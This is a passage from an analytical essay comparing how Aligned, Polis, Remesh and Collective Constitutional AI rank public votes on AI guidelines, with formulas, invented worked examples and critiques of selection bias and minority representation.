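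Whether Aligned accepts a guideline can depend on what else is in the pool. If the pool contains only ten guidelines, each with 90% approval, their intercepts are 0.29 and Aligned rejects them all. If ten more are added that everyone rates and nobody approves, the pool's average approval falls to 45%, the intercepts of the original ten rise to 0.53, and Aligned accepts those ten, although no votes on them have changed. Someone could cause this deliberately by submitting bad guidelines, provided that people rated them. The opposite is probably more likely to happen by accident. If the AI that refines proposals makes them more agreeable, average approval rises, and every guideline needs more approval to be accepted.

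How much this mattered in practice depends on the actual pool of guidelines. The clauses in the Remesh policies had 63% to 95% support, but a long process had already removed weaker ideas. Proposals straight from the public would presumably do worse on average. Real ratings also leave most of the vote matrix empty. A guideline rated mainly by generous raters gets a lower intercept than one with the same approval from strict raters, which is a sensible correction.

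Aligned could avoid most of the problem by applying a cut-off to the predicted vote of an average voter with no leaning, which is the guideline's intercept plus μ and the average voter intercept. Under the same assumptions, a guideline with 90% approval would score 0.82 on this measure in a pool that averages 50% approval, and 0.86 in a pool that averages 90%. The measure would still subtract any approval the model attributes to voters' leanings.

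### New guidelines and unfinished runs

All of this assumes that the program finishes adjusting its numbers, but it may not finish in 100 steps. Each new guideline starts with a random intercept, which has a 62.5% chance of being above the cut-off before the program uses any votes.

Such a run moves a guideline with 1% of all votes only about a fifth of the way to its best value. If the other numbers stay fixed, a guideline whose best value is 0.30, which should fail the intercept test, has a 61% chance of passing it after its first run. A guideline whose best value is 0.45, which should pass, has a 64% chance. At that point the test barely separates the two, and selection depends almost entirely on the 80% floor.

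Ten runs of 100 steps would sort these two guidelines correctly from any starting point. The notebook shows only one run, so we can't tell from it how many of the constitution's guidelines had been through enough runs.

### The score of an accepted guideline

Each accepted guideline also gets what the code calls a consensus score. With *r* for its approval rate and *b* for its intercept, the formula is

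score = (1.1 − *r*) × *b* + *r* − 0.1

The score starts at the approval rate minus 0.1, and the intercept then closes part of the remaining distance to 1. A guideline with 80% approval starts at 0.70, and an intercept of 0.38 closes 38% of the remaining 0.30, which brings it to 0.81. Here are four invented guidelines that all pass the tests:

| Approval | Intercept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
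| 80% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.94 |

In a pool with average approval of 50%, a unanimous guideline has an intercept of 0.59, so the intercepts in the table are nearly as far apart as they can be. Even so, the guideline with 95% approval and a barely passing intercept scores higher than the one with 80% approval and a very high intercept. For a typical accepted guideline, with 90% approval and an intercept of 0.45, one more point of approval adds 0.0055 to the score, almost three times the 0.0020 added by raising the intercept by 0.01.

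This is a strange choice for a bridging system, because the intercept is the part of the model that is supposed to measure approval across the divide. In the example with 90 majority voters, the guideline that every minority member rejects would score 0.88 in the solution that accepts it, while the unanimous guidelines would score 0.94. A reader who saw only these scores would have little reason to suspect that a whole group opposed one of the guidelines.

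The score does not affect acceptance. The notebook calculates it afterwards and sends it to the platform with the list of accepted guidelines, so the score's effect depends on how prominently the platform used it.

### The trial with 680 people

Shaotran and colleagues report 93% overall support for the 30 guidelines that came out of their first tests with 680 participants. They also report that the platform scales naturally and that people enjoyed it and had confidence in it.

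If the 93% is the average approval of the accepted guidelines, much of it results from how Aligned selects them. Aligned rejects any guideline with less than 80% approval, so the average can't be lower than that. The same votes would also be used both to select the guidelines and to measure their support, which raises the figure further. Suppose exactly 75% of the public approves of each proposal on a platform, and ten random people rate each one. About 53% of the proposals would get at least eight approvals by chance and meet the 80% floor. Their average approval in those same votes would be 86%.

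The intercept test would exaggerate this. In a pool where average approval is 75%, a guideline needs about 91% approval to pass, so one with ten ratings passes only if all ten raters approve. About 6% of the proposals would pass. The resulting constitution would have 100% measured support, although a quarter of the public rejects each guideline in it.

The real pool was surely more varied, and some guidelines probably deserved their ratings. If the 93% comes from a separate question about the whole constitution, the second kind of exaggeration is smaller, but participants would still be judging a list selected to match their votes. A clean measure of support requires showing the finished list to new people, as the Collective Dialogues team did with about 1,000 voters per policy. Its lower figures of 75% to 81% come from a harder test, so the comparison doesn't show that Aligned wrote more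 popular rules.

An overall figure also can't show whether the guidelines have support across different groups. If everyone rated all 30 guidelines, overall support would be about 93% if each person disliked two or three of them, but also if a bloc of about 48 people rejected all 30 and everyone else approved them all. The only support figures by group in OpenAI's report on the grants come from Collective Dialogues.

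Energize AI may have had the data to check approval within demographic groups. The notebook ends with an optional step that downloads participants' demographic data from Prolific, the recruitment site that the Remesh team also used, and sends it to the Aligned platform. Calculating the lowest approval in each age group or other segment would have taken a few more lines of code. A segment with 10% of the 680 participants would have 68 people, and the precision of its approval rates would depend on how many of them had rated each guideline.

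At Demo Day, someone asked how the team would answer a person who objected that they had never voted for these principles. According to the attendee's notes, the answer was "fully open / open source". Open code lets outsiders find problems like the ones above, but it is a weaker answer to the objection, which is about who took part.

### After the grant

Shaotran and colleagues had invited other AI labs to connect to Aligned. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on the grant programme, reports that many of the grant teams had the impression that even OpenAI did not care much about the final results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. However, OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. The comment also reports that many teams applied their methods to subjects other than AI, but Energize AI is not one of its two examples.

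The shared repository where OpenAI (2023) published the teams' code had not changed since March 2024 when a mirror site checked it in January 2025. Energize AI seems to have turned to other work by then. In February 2025, The Almanac, a local California newspaper, described it as a company that provides scheduling assistance. Shaotran had taken a break from Harvard in 2024 to start a company, according to a LinkedIn post that the newspaper cites.

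WIRED had named Shaotran as one of the engineers working for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which was then gaining access to US government computer systems. That report prompted the Daily Dot's *He's working on Elon Musk's 'plutocratic coup'* (2025), which contrasted his job with the Aligned paper's criticism of AI labs for making decisions "behind closed doors". Neither outlet mentions any later use of the guidelines.

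## How Polis measures consensus across opinion groups

Polis groups participants by how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying its estimated agreement rates across the groups. This score, called *group-informed consensus*, predates both of the 2023 experiments. Two projects used Polis to ask the public about AI that year, and one of them used the score to choose principles for a language model.

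### From votes to opinion groups

Polis dates from 2012. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe how it works in *Polis* (2021). An organiser posts a question and usually a few seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time, in partly random order, and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements, ideally with one idea each, but they can't reply to other people's, which makes it harder to drag a discussion off topic.

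In the vote matrix, agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Polis drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills every empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It uses these filled-in values only to work out who votes alike, whereas Remesh includes its predicted votes in the agreement rates.

The next step, *principal component analysis*, looks for the directions in which participants differ most. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with a second and reject a third, a single axis can summarize all three votes. Polis keeps the two most informative axes and places everyone on a flat map. People with few votes would all end up near the middle, because most of their cells contain averages, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by

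√(*C* / *C*ₚ)

where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

Polis then clusters the people on the map with *k-means*, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. It tries two to five clusters and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters, which become the opinion groups. Early in a conversation the best number can change with almost every vote, so Polis adopts a new number only after it scores best four times in a row.

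To describe a group, Polis looks for statements on which its members vote differently from everyone else. It divides the estimated agreement rate inside the group by the rate outside it. If the rates are 75% and 22%, for example, members are about 3.4 times as likely to agree. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a statement with only a few votes doesn't rank first by chance. If the group has no statement that it typically agrees with more than others do, Polis uses one that it typically rejects.

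In 2015, for example, nearly 2,000 people took part in a Polis consultation in Taiwan on the ride-hailing company Uber. After moderation and the seven-vote minimum, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against. The opponents' typical statements were about public safety and unfair competition with taxis, while the supporters' praised Uber's service. Both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for passengers. Opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve.

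An organiser therefore gets a map of the disagreement as well as a list of popular statements. Participants can also read the typical statements of other groups to learn the views of people who think differently, according to *Opinion Groups*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis.

### The consensus score

Small and colleagues call the score "group-aware consensus". For each statement, it is the product over all opinion groups of

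(agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Polis's formula and checked their version against official Polis scores.

Here is an invented case with three groups. In group A, 60 people have voted on a statement and 48 agree. In group B, 20 out of 28 agree. Only three people in group C have seen the statement, and all three agree. The score is

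49/62 × 21/30 × 4/5 = 0.79 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.44

Without the added 1 and 2, it would be 0.80 × 0.71 × 1 ≈ 0.57. The constants hardly affect groups A and B, but they stop Polis from treating three votes as proof of unanimity. The table shows what happens to the score as more votes come in from group C:

| Votes in group C | Estimate if all agree | Score | Estimate if all disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
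| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of one half, which halves the score. This is a reasonable guess for a new statement, but a good statement can rank low just because one group hasn't seen it yet.

Passes count as votes in the formula, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does, even if the person passed because they were unsure or because the statement didn't concern them.

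The software also influences which statements collect votes. The weight it gives a statement when it picks the next one to show is

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of all voters who agree and pass. *E* measures how much a vote on the statement helps to place someone on the map, and *N* is the number of votes so far. The last factor starts at 9 and falls towards 1, which strongly favours new statements. After that, popularity matters a lot. Because of the square, a statement with 80% agreement has 64 times the weight of one with 10%, all else being equal. A high *E* can offset some of this gap for divisive statements, but people may soon stop seeing an idea that only a small group likes.

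### What multiplication does

A statement can score low because one group rejects it, however small that group is. Suppose 1,000 participants split into a group of 960, who all agree with a statement, and a group of 40, of whom only four agree. Overall approval is 96%, but the score is about 0.12. A statement with 60% agreement in both groups scores 0.36. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the purpose of the measure as countering a "tyranny of the majority".

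Max-min bridging agreement gives a small group similar power, but it depends only on the group with the lowest agreement, while a product of the groups' agreement rates changes when any group's rate changes. Raising agreement in one group from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, and raising it from 80% to 90% multiplies it by about 1.13, so the same gain raises the score more in a group with lower agreement.

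Group size doesn't appear in the formula, so each approval from the smaller group counts for more. Blair and colleagues consider a group of 70 and a group of 30, and statements that 60 people in total approve. If 60% of each group approves, the product of the rates is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, the product is 0.43 × 1 = 0.43, so the second statement ranks higher even though 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't approve of it. With the total fixed, the product is highest when both groups have the same number of approvers. The score can therefore rank the minority's favorite above a statement that most people in both groups like, which goes beyond protecting a minority from rules it rejects.

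Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, because every group adds another factor below 1. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. You can therefore compare scores within a conversation, but not across conversations.

This protection depends on Polis finding the group. Polis forms at most five clusters, and a bloc of 30 people who land in a cluster of 400 can lower that cluster's agreement rate by only 7.5 percentage points, even if all of them object. Some blocs are hard to find because the map has only two dimensions. In the Uber consultation, its two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in the votes. Much of the rest was probably noise, but a group that disagreed with others about something unrelated to those axes would have been scattered across the map.

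### How much depends on the clusters

The Computational Democracy Project says in *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups, and it acknowledges that the consensus score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

Blair and colleagues applied their version of the Polis score to votes from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 people had marked every candidate they approved of. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval and support from across the political spectrum, but the score ranked him 11th out of 12. The researchers attribute this to the particular clusters that the method found. No votes were missing, so sparse data can't explain the result.

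They also hid some of the votes in this election and the 2002 election, then checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it gave with all the votes. The Polis score became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes were visible. When they imitated the way Polis picks statements to show, its rankings with few visible votes were negatively correlated with its rankings from all the votes. In the public collection of Polis datasets they used, the median conversation has only 15.5% of its possible votes.

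This test is probably too harsh on Polis. The elections had 16 and 12 candidates, so a voter with 15% of their votes visible has about two left. Blair and colleagues say their version of Polis drops voters with fewer than seven votes. If the votes are hidden at random, a binomial calculation suggests that only about 15 of the 2,597 voters from 2002 and two of the 2,836 from 2007 would remain to form the clusters. In a real conversation with 275 statements, 15% would be about 41 votes per person.

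The proposed alternative averages over many ways of dividing the voters instead of choosing one set of groups. Each statement divides them into those who approved it and those who didn't, and the method measures how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each division. One version adds up the disagreement between every pair of people who approve the statement being scored, where disagreement is the share of all statements on which the two voted differently. A small bloc no longer has to form a cluster to affect the score, but its influence is limited because this version weights each division by 4*w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the share of voters on one side. A division of 3% against 97% therefore has about 12% of the weight of an even one.

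Anyone with the exported votes can also replace the product with another measure. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) presents a conversation from March 2026 in which 62 people voted on acceptable uses of AI in care, government and everyday life. It selects its lead statement by overall support and by support in whichever of three clusters supported it least. The selected statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in the cluster where support was lowest.

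### Recursive Public

vTaiwan and Chatham House ran the grant project Recursive Public with the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes three sets of participants: 528 people from 52 countries, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The team didn't aim for a representative sample. About half of the first set lived in the UK, about half worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men.

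The project used both the agreement and the divisions that Polis reveals. Participants first discussed what should top the agenda for AI, and contentious subjects then went to a "deep dive". One deep dive was about whether AI should change its answers according to local culture or law on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights.

| Discussion | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
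|---|---|---|---|
| Global agenda | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Regional and cultural variation (youth group) | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Human rights and local differences (Taiwan) | 75 | 43 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people who agree on broad questions may disagree on narrower decisions. The figures are consistent with this, but the participants changed along with the questions. The figures are also overall agreement rates, so they can't show whether a particular group objected.

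The deep dive also shows how voters can support both sides of a question. The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort the statements into themes. Statements in favor of universal principles for AI received 281 agree votes and 86 disagree votes (77% agreement, excluding passes), while statements in favor of adapting AI to local norms received 255 and 104 (71%). Agreement was much lower on a statement that made the conflict explicit. When asked whether ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, 74 people agreed and 195 disagreed.

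### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's training method uses a *constitution*, a list of principles by which a model judges which of two answers is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco, asked 1,002 Americans to write and vote on such principles, then trained a model on the results. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

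Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Even if all the votes were on those 275 statements, they would fill only about 14% of the vote matrix.

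Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues' chart shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, for a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the number of participants they report. Across the statements, group-informed consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95, to keep the two constitutions comparable and reduce the risk of training problems. The lowest-ranked statement included scored 0.723. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, the minimum score would have been higher.

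With two groups, a score of 0.723 can come from 85% agreement in each, or from 100% in one and 72% in the other. If the groups voted in proportion to their size, a statement would need at least about 82% overall agreement to reach this threshold. The same threshold would require 90% in each of three groups with equal agreement, and 94% in each of five, so another project can't simply copy the number.

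After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 principles. Many are hard to object to, such as choosing the response that is "most respectful", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities". Others are more distinctive, such as one on adapting to people with disabilities and several on balance and objectivity. About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's list.

The seed statements partly show what the ranking filtered out. The researchers wrote 21 and marked eight as potentially controversial. Only one of those eight, against endorsing conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final list, compared with about ten of the other 13. The missing statements include prioritizing the needs of marginalized communities, protecting free speech even when content is offensive, and acting in support of democracy. Huang and colleagues don't report the votes on each of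 these, so some may have had low agreement in every group instead of dividing the groups.

Huang and colleagues name two proposed principles that failed for lack of consensus between the groups. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. With neither in the constitution, the model has no instruction from the public on which should prevail. They acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and that they weighted every principle equally although some probably matter more to people than others.

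The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the moon landing was faked. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

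## The same votes ranked by each rule

The methods' rankings differ most when a small group objects to something everyone else likes. In this invented example, three groups vote on four statements about how an AI assistant should behave. Group A has 50% of the voters, group B has 40%, and group C, perhaps a religious community, has 10%. Everybody votes on every statement, so there are no missing votes to predict.

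| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, a mild rule | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| S2, a rule that hurts C | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| S3, C's own demand | 45% | 40% | 98% |
| S4, a rule that splits A and B | 90% | 35% | 60% |

### When the ranking can see all three groups

Here are the results, with the Polis product calculated without its added constants:

| Statement | Overall approval | Max-min | Polis product | Aligned's 80% floor |
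|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (mild) | 82% (2nd) | 75% (1st) | 0.51 (1st) | Passes |
| S2 (hurts C) | 86.5% (1st) | 10% (4th) | 0.09 (4th) | Passes |
| S3 (C's demand) | 48.3% (4th) | 40% (2nd) | 0.18 (3rd) | Fails |
| S4 (splits A and B) | 65% (3rd) | 35% (3rd) | 0.19 (2nd) | Fails |

Overall approval ranks S2 first, although nine in ten members of C reject it. Max-min and the Polis product both rank S1 first and S2 last. The Computational Democracy Project intends the Polis product to be more likely to pick an option with 70–80% support in every group than one that wins through the support of a couple of large groups. Among 1,000 voters, choosing S1 over S2 means that 65 more members of C, but 110 fewer members of A and B, get a rule they agree with.

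Many people would accept that trade, because S1 is nearly as popular as S2. Both bridging measures also put S3 above S2, which is harder to defend because S3 has less than half of the vote and S2 has 86.5%.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an extreme case. All 100 Republicans in a group agree on one set of issues and all 100 Democrats on another, but one Republican and one Democrat also agree with each other on a couple of issues. If nobody else shares their view, a statement expressing it has 1% agreement in each party. Max-min ranks that statement first because every other statement has 0% agreement in one of the parties. The Polis formula avoids this result because its constants turn 0 votes out of 100 into an estimate of about 1%. A statement with unanimous support in one party and none in the other scores 0.0097, while the statement that only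 two people support scores 0.0004.

Hafid and colleagues warn that one very disadvantaged group can dominate a max-min objective and force an algorithm to sacrifice overall quality. They therefore use the median group instead of the worst-off one to measure how well a selection of statements represents political groups. But a median would not help C, because S2 has the highest median agreement rate across the three groups, 95%, and that median would stay the same even if every member of C rejected S2.

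Max-min and the Polis product give different statements second place. Max-min ranks S3, group C's demand, second because its lowest rate in any group is 40%, against 35% for S4. The Polis product also counts the other groups, so S4's 90% in group A puts it slightly ahead. An organiser with room for two statements would therefore get S1 and S3 from max-min, S1 and S4 from Polis, and S2 and S1 from overall approval. Second place might not matter if statements had to meet a minimum standard. Only S1 would pass the Remesh team's 2024 thresholds of more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment.

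S3's max-min score would still be 40% if C's support fell from 98% to 40%, but its Polis product would fall from 0.18 to 0.07. Neither score reflects how much C's members care about S3.

The more flexible formula that Konya, Schirch and colleagues proposed but didn't use is a compromise. If each group's weight is the square root of its size, C's weight in the average rises from 10% to 19%. S1, the mild rule, then wins narrowly with 81%. S2, the statement that hurts C, comes second with 79% instead of last, followed by S4 with 63% and S3 with 53%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much power a tenth of the voters should have to block a popular rule.

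Aligned's 80% floor removes S3 and S4, assuming enough people have rated them for their measured approval to be close to the true rate. S1 and S2 also have to pass the intercept test. Their intercepts depend on the individual votes and on the other guidelines in the pool, so they can't be calculated from the three percentages for each statement, and Aligned might accept both statements, one or neither. If it accepted both with equal intercepts, S2 would get the higher consensus score because its overall approval is higher.

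### When nobody records group C

Max-min ranks S2 last only because the organisers know who belongs to C. Suppose they record age and gender but not religion, and all three groups have the same mix of ages and genders. Every segment is then 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, and its agreement rates match the overall rates. Max-min gives the same order as overall approval, and S2 moves from last place to first without anyone changing a vote.

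The results screen would make S2 look like an excellent bridging statement, with 86.5% agreement among the young, the old, men and women.

Recording a different divide doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the organisers can tell A from B by a question about party, and C's members make up 10% of each party's supporters:

| Segments the organisers record | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
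| A, B and C | 75% | 10% | 40% | 35% | S1, S3, S4, S2 |
| Two parties, each 10% C | 79.5% | 86.5% | 45.8% | 37.5% | S2, S1, S3, S4 |
| Age and gender only | 82% | 86.5% | 48.3% | 65% | S2, S1, S4, S3 |

In the second row, max-min ranks S4 last because it divides the parties. The ranking still can't reflect that S2 divides C from everybody else.

The organisers don't necessarily have to ask about religion itself. Suppose C's members tend to live in cities and make up a share *c* of city dwellers, while A and B keep their usual proportions among the rest. Agreement in the city is then

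S1: 82.8% − 7.8*c* percentage points

S2: 95% − 85*c* percentage points

S2 drops below S1 once *c* exceeds about 0.16. At *c* = 0.30, S2 has 69.5% agreement in the city and S1 has 80.4%. A trait only loosely related to membership in C can therefore put S1 first, although when *c* is near 0.16 the difference between S1 and S2 is so small that chance could easily hide it.

Organisers have to identify the right trait before the dialogue starts. For the Israeli and Palestinian project, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues chose traits likely to reflect the relevant divisions and added others to check whether the participants were representative. They also had to keep participants statistically anonymous, which limits what organisers can ask. This probably affects small groups most, because a rare trait makes a person easier to identify. The 2023 policy runs required at least 100 people per segment,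 so C would only just qualify among 1,000 voters.

According to Hafid and colleagues, bridging by recorded groups requires sensitive information, such as political leanings, and is only as good as that information. In the Remesh data they used, participants placed themselves in one of five categories from very liberal to very conservative. Those categories would not identify a religious minority whose members were spread across them.

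The choice of groups also affects which statements benefit. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms commonly bridge between left-leaning and right-leaning users, which could make moderate comments more visible at the expense of people with more ideological views. In the paper's example, fans of two rival basketball teams share a forum, and the only posts both sides like are about a player who has played for both teams. A bridging-based ranking would favour those posts over the subjects that most fans came to discuss.

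### When Polis has to find the groups

Polis can find C without asking anyone about religion, because C's members vote alike on S2 and S3. It would need more than these four statements, since it drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, so suppose that they are part of a longer conversation. The scores then depend on which people Polis puts together:

| Clusters | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
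| A, B and C | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | S1, S4, S3, S2 |
| A with B; C | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.39 | S1, S3, S4, S2 |
| A; B with C | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.36 | S2, S1, S4, S3 |
| A with C; B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.30 | S2, S1, S4, S3 |

S2 comes last if C has its own cluster and first if C shares one with either of the larger groups. In both of the last two rows, S2 would meet the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's public constitution and S1 would not.

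Even with the right clusters, C's objection lowers S2's score less when C casts few votes. If each statement has only 50 votes, divided among the groups in proportion to their size, about five come from C. Five votes are weak evidence that C objects, so the constants raise S2's score from 0.09 to 0.18, above S3 and level with S4.

This gives C some control that it doesn't have under max-min with recorded segments. Its members can become visible by voting on more statements, especially ones on which they disagree with others. Under max-min, voting can't create a segment for C if the organisers haven't asked about the trait that defines it.

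### When there is only one line of disagreement

Aligned places all voters on a single learned line. In this example, the line could represent the disagreement between C and everybody else or the one between A and B.

By a rough calculation from the group averages, the difference between C and the rest accounts for about 58% of the variation between groups across the four statements, and the difference between A and B for 42%. If the pool contained one more statement with the same votes as S4, the difference between A and B would account for 59%. A line that follows the largest disagreement would then separate A from B, and C's objection to S2 would no longer show up as a difference in viewpoint. Aligned's own result would also depend on its penalties and starting values.

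Once the line separates A from B, S2 appears to divide hardly anyone, because both groups agree with it at the same rate. C's votes only lower its overall approval from 95% to 86.5%, which is still above the floor.

Community Notes has a similar limitation, and its data show a second disagreement much larger than C's. *Two Fault Lines* fitted a model with two lines to the ratings. The first line corresponded to left and right, and the researchers interpreted the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7% of those with the most.

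The single-line model scored the notes that divided people along the second line as less helpful and only weakly polarized. It didn't show that people at one end of that line supported them. Some of these notes may have been worse, and adding the second line didn't raise their intercepts. But the comparison suggests that a disagreement the model can't represent may still block a note if enough people are on each side. On X, the second line was almost as important as the first, whereas C has only a tenth of the voters, so it can't lower S2's approval by much.

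Conversely, Revel and Pénigaud say that, as far as they understand, the way Community Notes fits its model produces polarized leanings even when the votes are not polarized. An organiser who sees two camps in the model's output should therefore check whether they exist in the votes.

### What participants can check

Members of group C who suspect that the ranking ignored their objection would have a much better chance of confirming it on some of the three platforms than on others.

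On Remesh, only the moderator sees the results for each segment. If the organisers published them, anyone could easily find the lowest rate, but nobody could recount the votes behind it, because most of those votes are predictions.

Polis lets organisers decide how much to show. Small and colleagues describe a simple display with a few divisive and widely supported statements, and a fuller one with the map of participants and the statements that set each group apart. A detailed report also lets users sort statements by consensus score. A participant with the vote counts for each group could check a score on a calculator, but would need the full vote data and the software to check the groups themselves. Small and colleagues also reported a software bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if participants had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, this nearly cancelled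 the adjustment Polis makes to the map positions of people who had cast few votes. Although the code is open, few participants could have found such an error.

Running the notebook from Energize AI (2023) on the real votes requires an access key to the company's server. A comment in the code says that it accepts guidelines with 80% support or less, but the code does the reverse. Even someone with the key would have to explain an intercept that depends on all the other votes.

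Revel, Milli and colleagues point out that under max-min and the product, another approval can never lower a statement's score if everything else stays the same. A participant can therefore support a statement without worrying that the vote will hurt it. This is only certain while the groups stay fixed and the votes are real rather than predicted, because a new vote can change the clusters in Polis, the predicted votes in Remesh, or the estimated leanings in Aligned.

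| | Overall approval | Max-min on Remesh | Polis product | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of groups | None | Traits that organisers choose and record | Clusters of people who vote alike | No groups, only positions on one learned line |
| Weight of group size | Proportional | None | None, apart from the effect of the constants when votes are few | Proportional in the 80% floor, indirect in the intercept |
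| Effect of one group that rejects a statement completely | Limits approval to 100% minus the group's share | Score falls to 0% | Score falls close to zero | A group of more than 20% blocks the statement; a smaller one can only do so through the intercept |
| Fixed threshold | None | None in 2023; more than 75% overall and 66% in every segment in 2024 | None | Intercept above 0.375, at least five ratings and at least 80% approval |
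| Data needed | Votes | Votes, predictions of the missing votes, and personal traits | Votes, with at least seven from each participant | Votes, with at least five on each guideline |
| How easily a participant can check the result | Easily, from the vote counts | Easy to find the lowest rate, but not to verify it | Easy to check the multiplication, hard to check the clusters | Very hard without the votes, the stored values and the ability to run the code |

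## What happens to positions that small groups hold strongly

Bridging-based ranking can help a small group stop a rule that most people like, but it usually works against one that wants a rule hardly anyone else has asked for.

### Blocking a rule and getting one adopted

Under max-min, a group can block a rule alone if the organisers have recorded the trait its members share. The group's own agreement rate then sets the score, as group C's did for S2 in the earlier example. The Polis product has a similar effect if the software finds the group.

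The same group needs agreement from every other group to get a rule adopted. Even if all its members agree with the rule, the rule's max-min score can't exceed the lowest agreement rate among the other groups. This is why C's demand, S3, never ranked first.

The outcome often depends on people who don't care either way. Suppose blind users make up 5% of participants, and all of them want an AI assistant to describe in words every chart it draws. Of the other participants, 30% like the idea, 10% dislike it and 60% are indifferent. Their agreement rate depends on what each platform lets the indifferent people do:

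| What the indifferent people do | Agreement among participants who aren't blind |
|---|---|
| Split evenly between agree and disagree on Remesh | 60% |
| Pass on Polis | 30% |
| Skip the guideline on Aligned | 75% |
| Rate it on Aligned, but not as "helpful" | 30% |

Even in the third row, overall approval is 78% with the blind users included, just below Aligned's 80% floor, so the proposal fails even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than three to one.

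Sometimes the people whose approval a group needs are absent. According to *Two Fault Lines*, the smallest language communities on X lose notes because they have too few raters to provide the cross-group agreement a note needs, although the ranking rule doesn't discriminate against them. The paper recommends recruiting more raters in those languages and, where there are still too few, using fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

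### What an agree vote leaves out

*Intensity* is how much an outcome matters to a person. An agree vote counts the same whether the outcome is trivial or vital to the voter.

Suppose 80 of 100 people agree with a rule that benefits each of them by 1 unit on some scale, and the other 20 disagree. If the rule harms each of the 20 by half a unit, the 100 people gain 70 units in total. If it harms each of the 20 by 10 units, the 100 people lose 120 units in total, even though the votes are the same.

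Bridging doesn't distinguish these cases either, because its score depends on how the objectors are distributed across groups, not on how much they care. If the 20 objectors form a recognised group, the max-min score is 0% whether they are mildly annoyed or badly harmed. If they are spread evenly over the recorded segments, it is 80% in both cases.

Political theorists have long argued about whether a majority should prevail over a minority that cares more. Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) considers a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another. Dahl thought that even people who accept majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case, and wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic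 Theory*, quote this passage and object that Dahl gives no ethical justification for the exception, though he appeals to the value of stability.

The article *Voting Squared* has a similar example. Nearly half of a community, including many older residents and parents of small children, would gain a lot from a new park, but slightly more than half would mildly prefer not to spend tax money on it. The opponents can stop the project even if the supporters would gain more than the opponents would lose. Bridging wouldn't help, because the supporters would still need approval from the people who don't want to pay.

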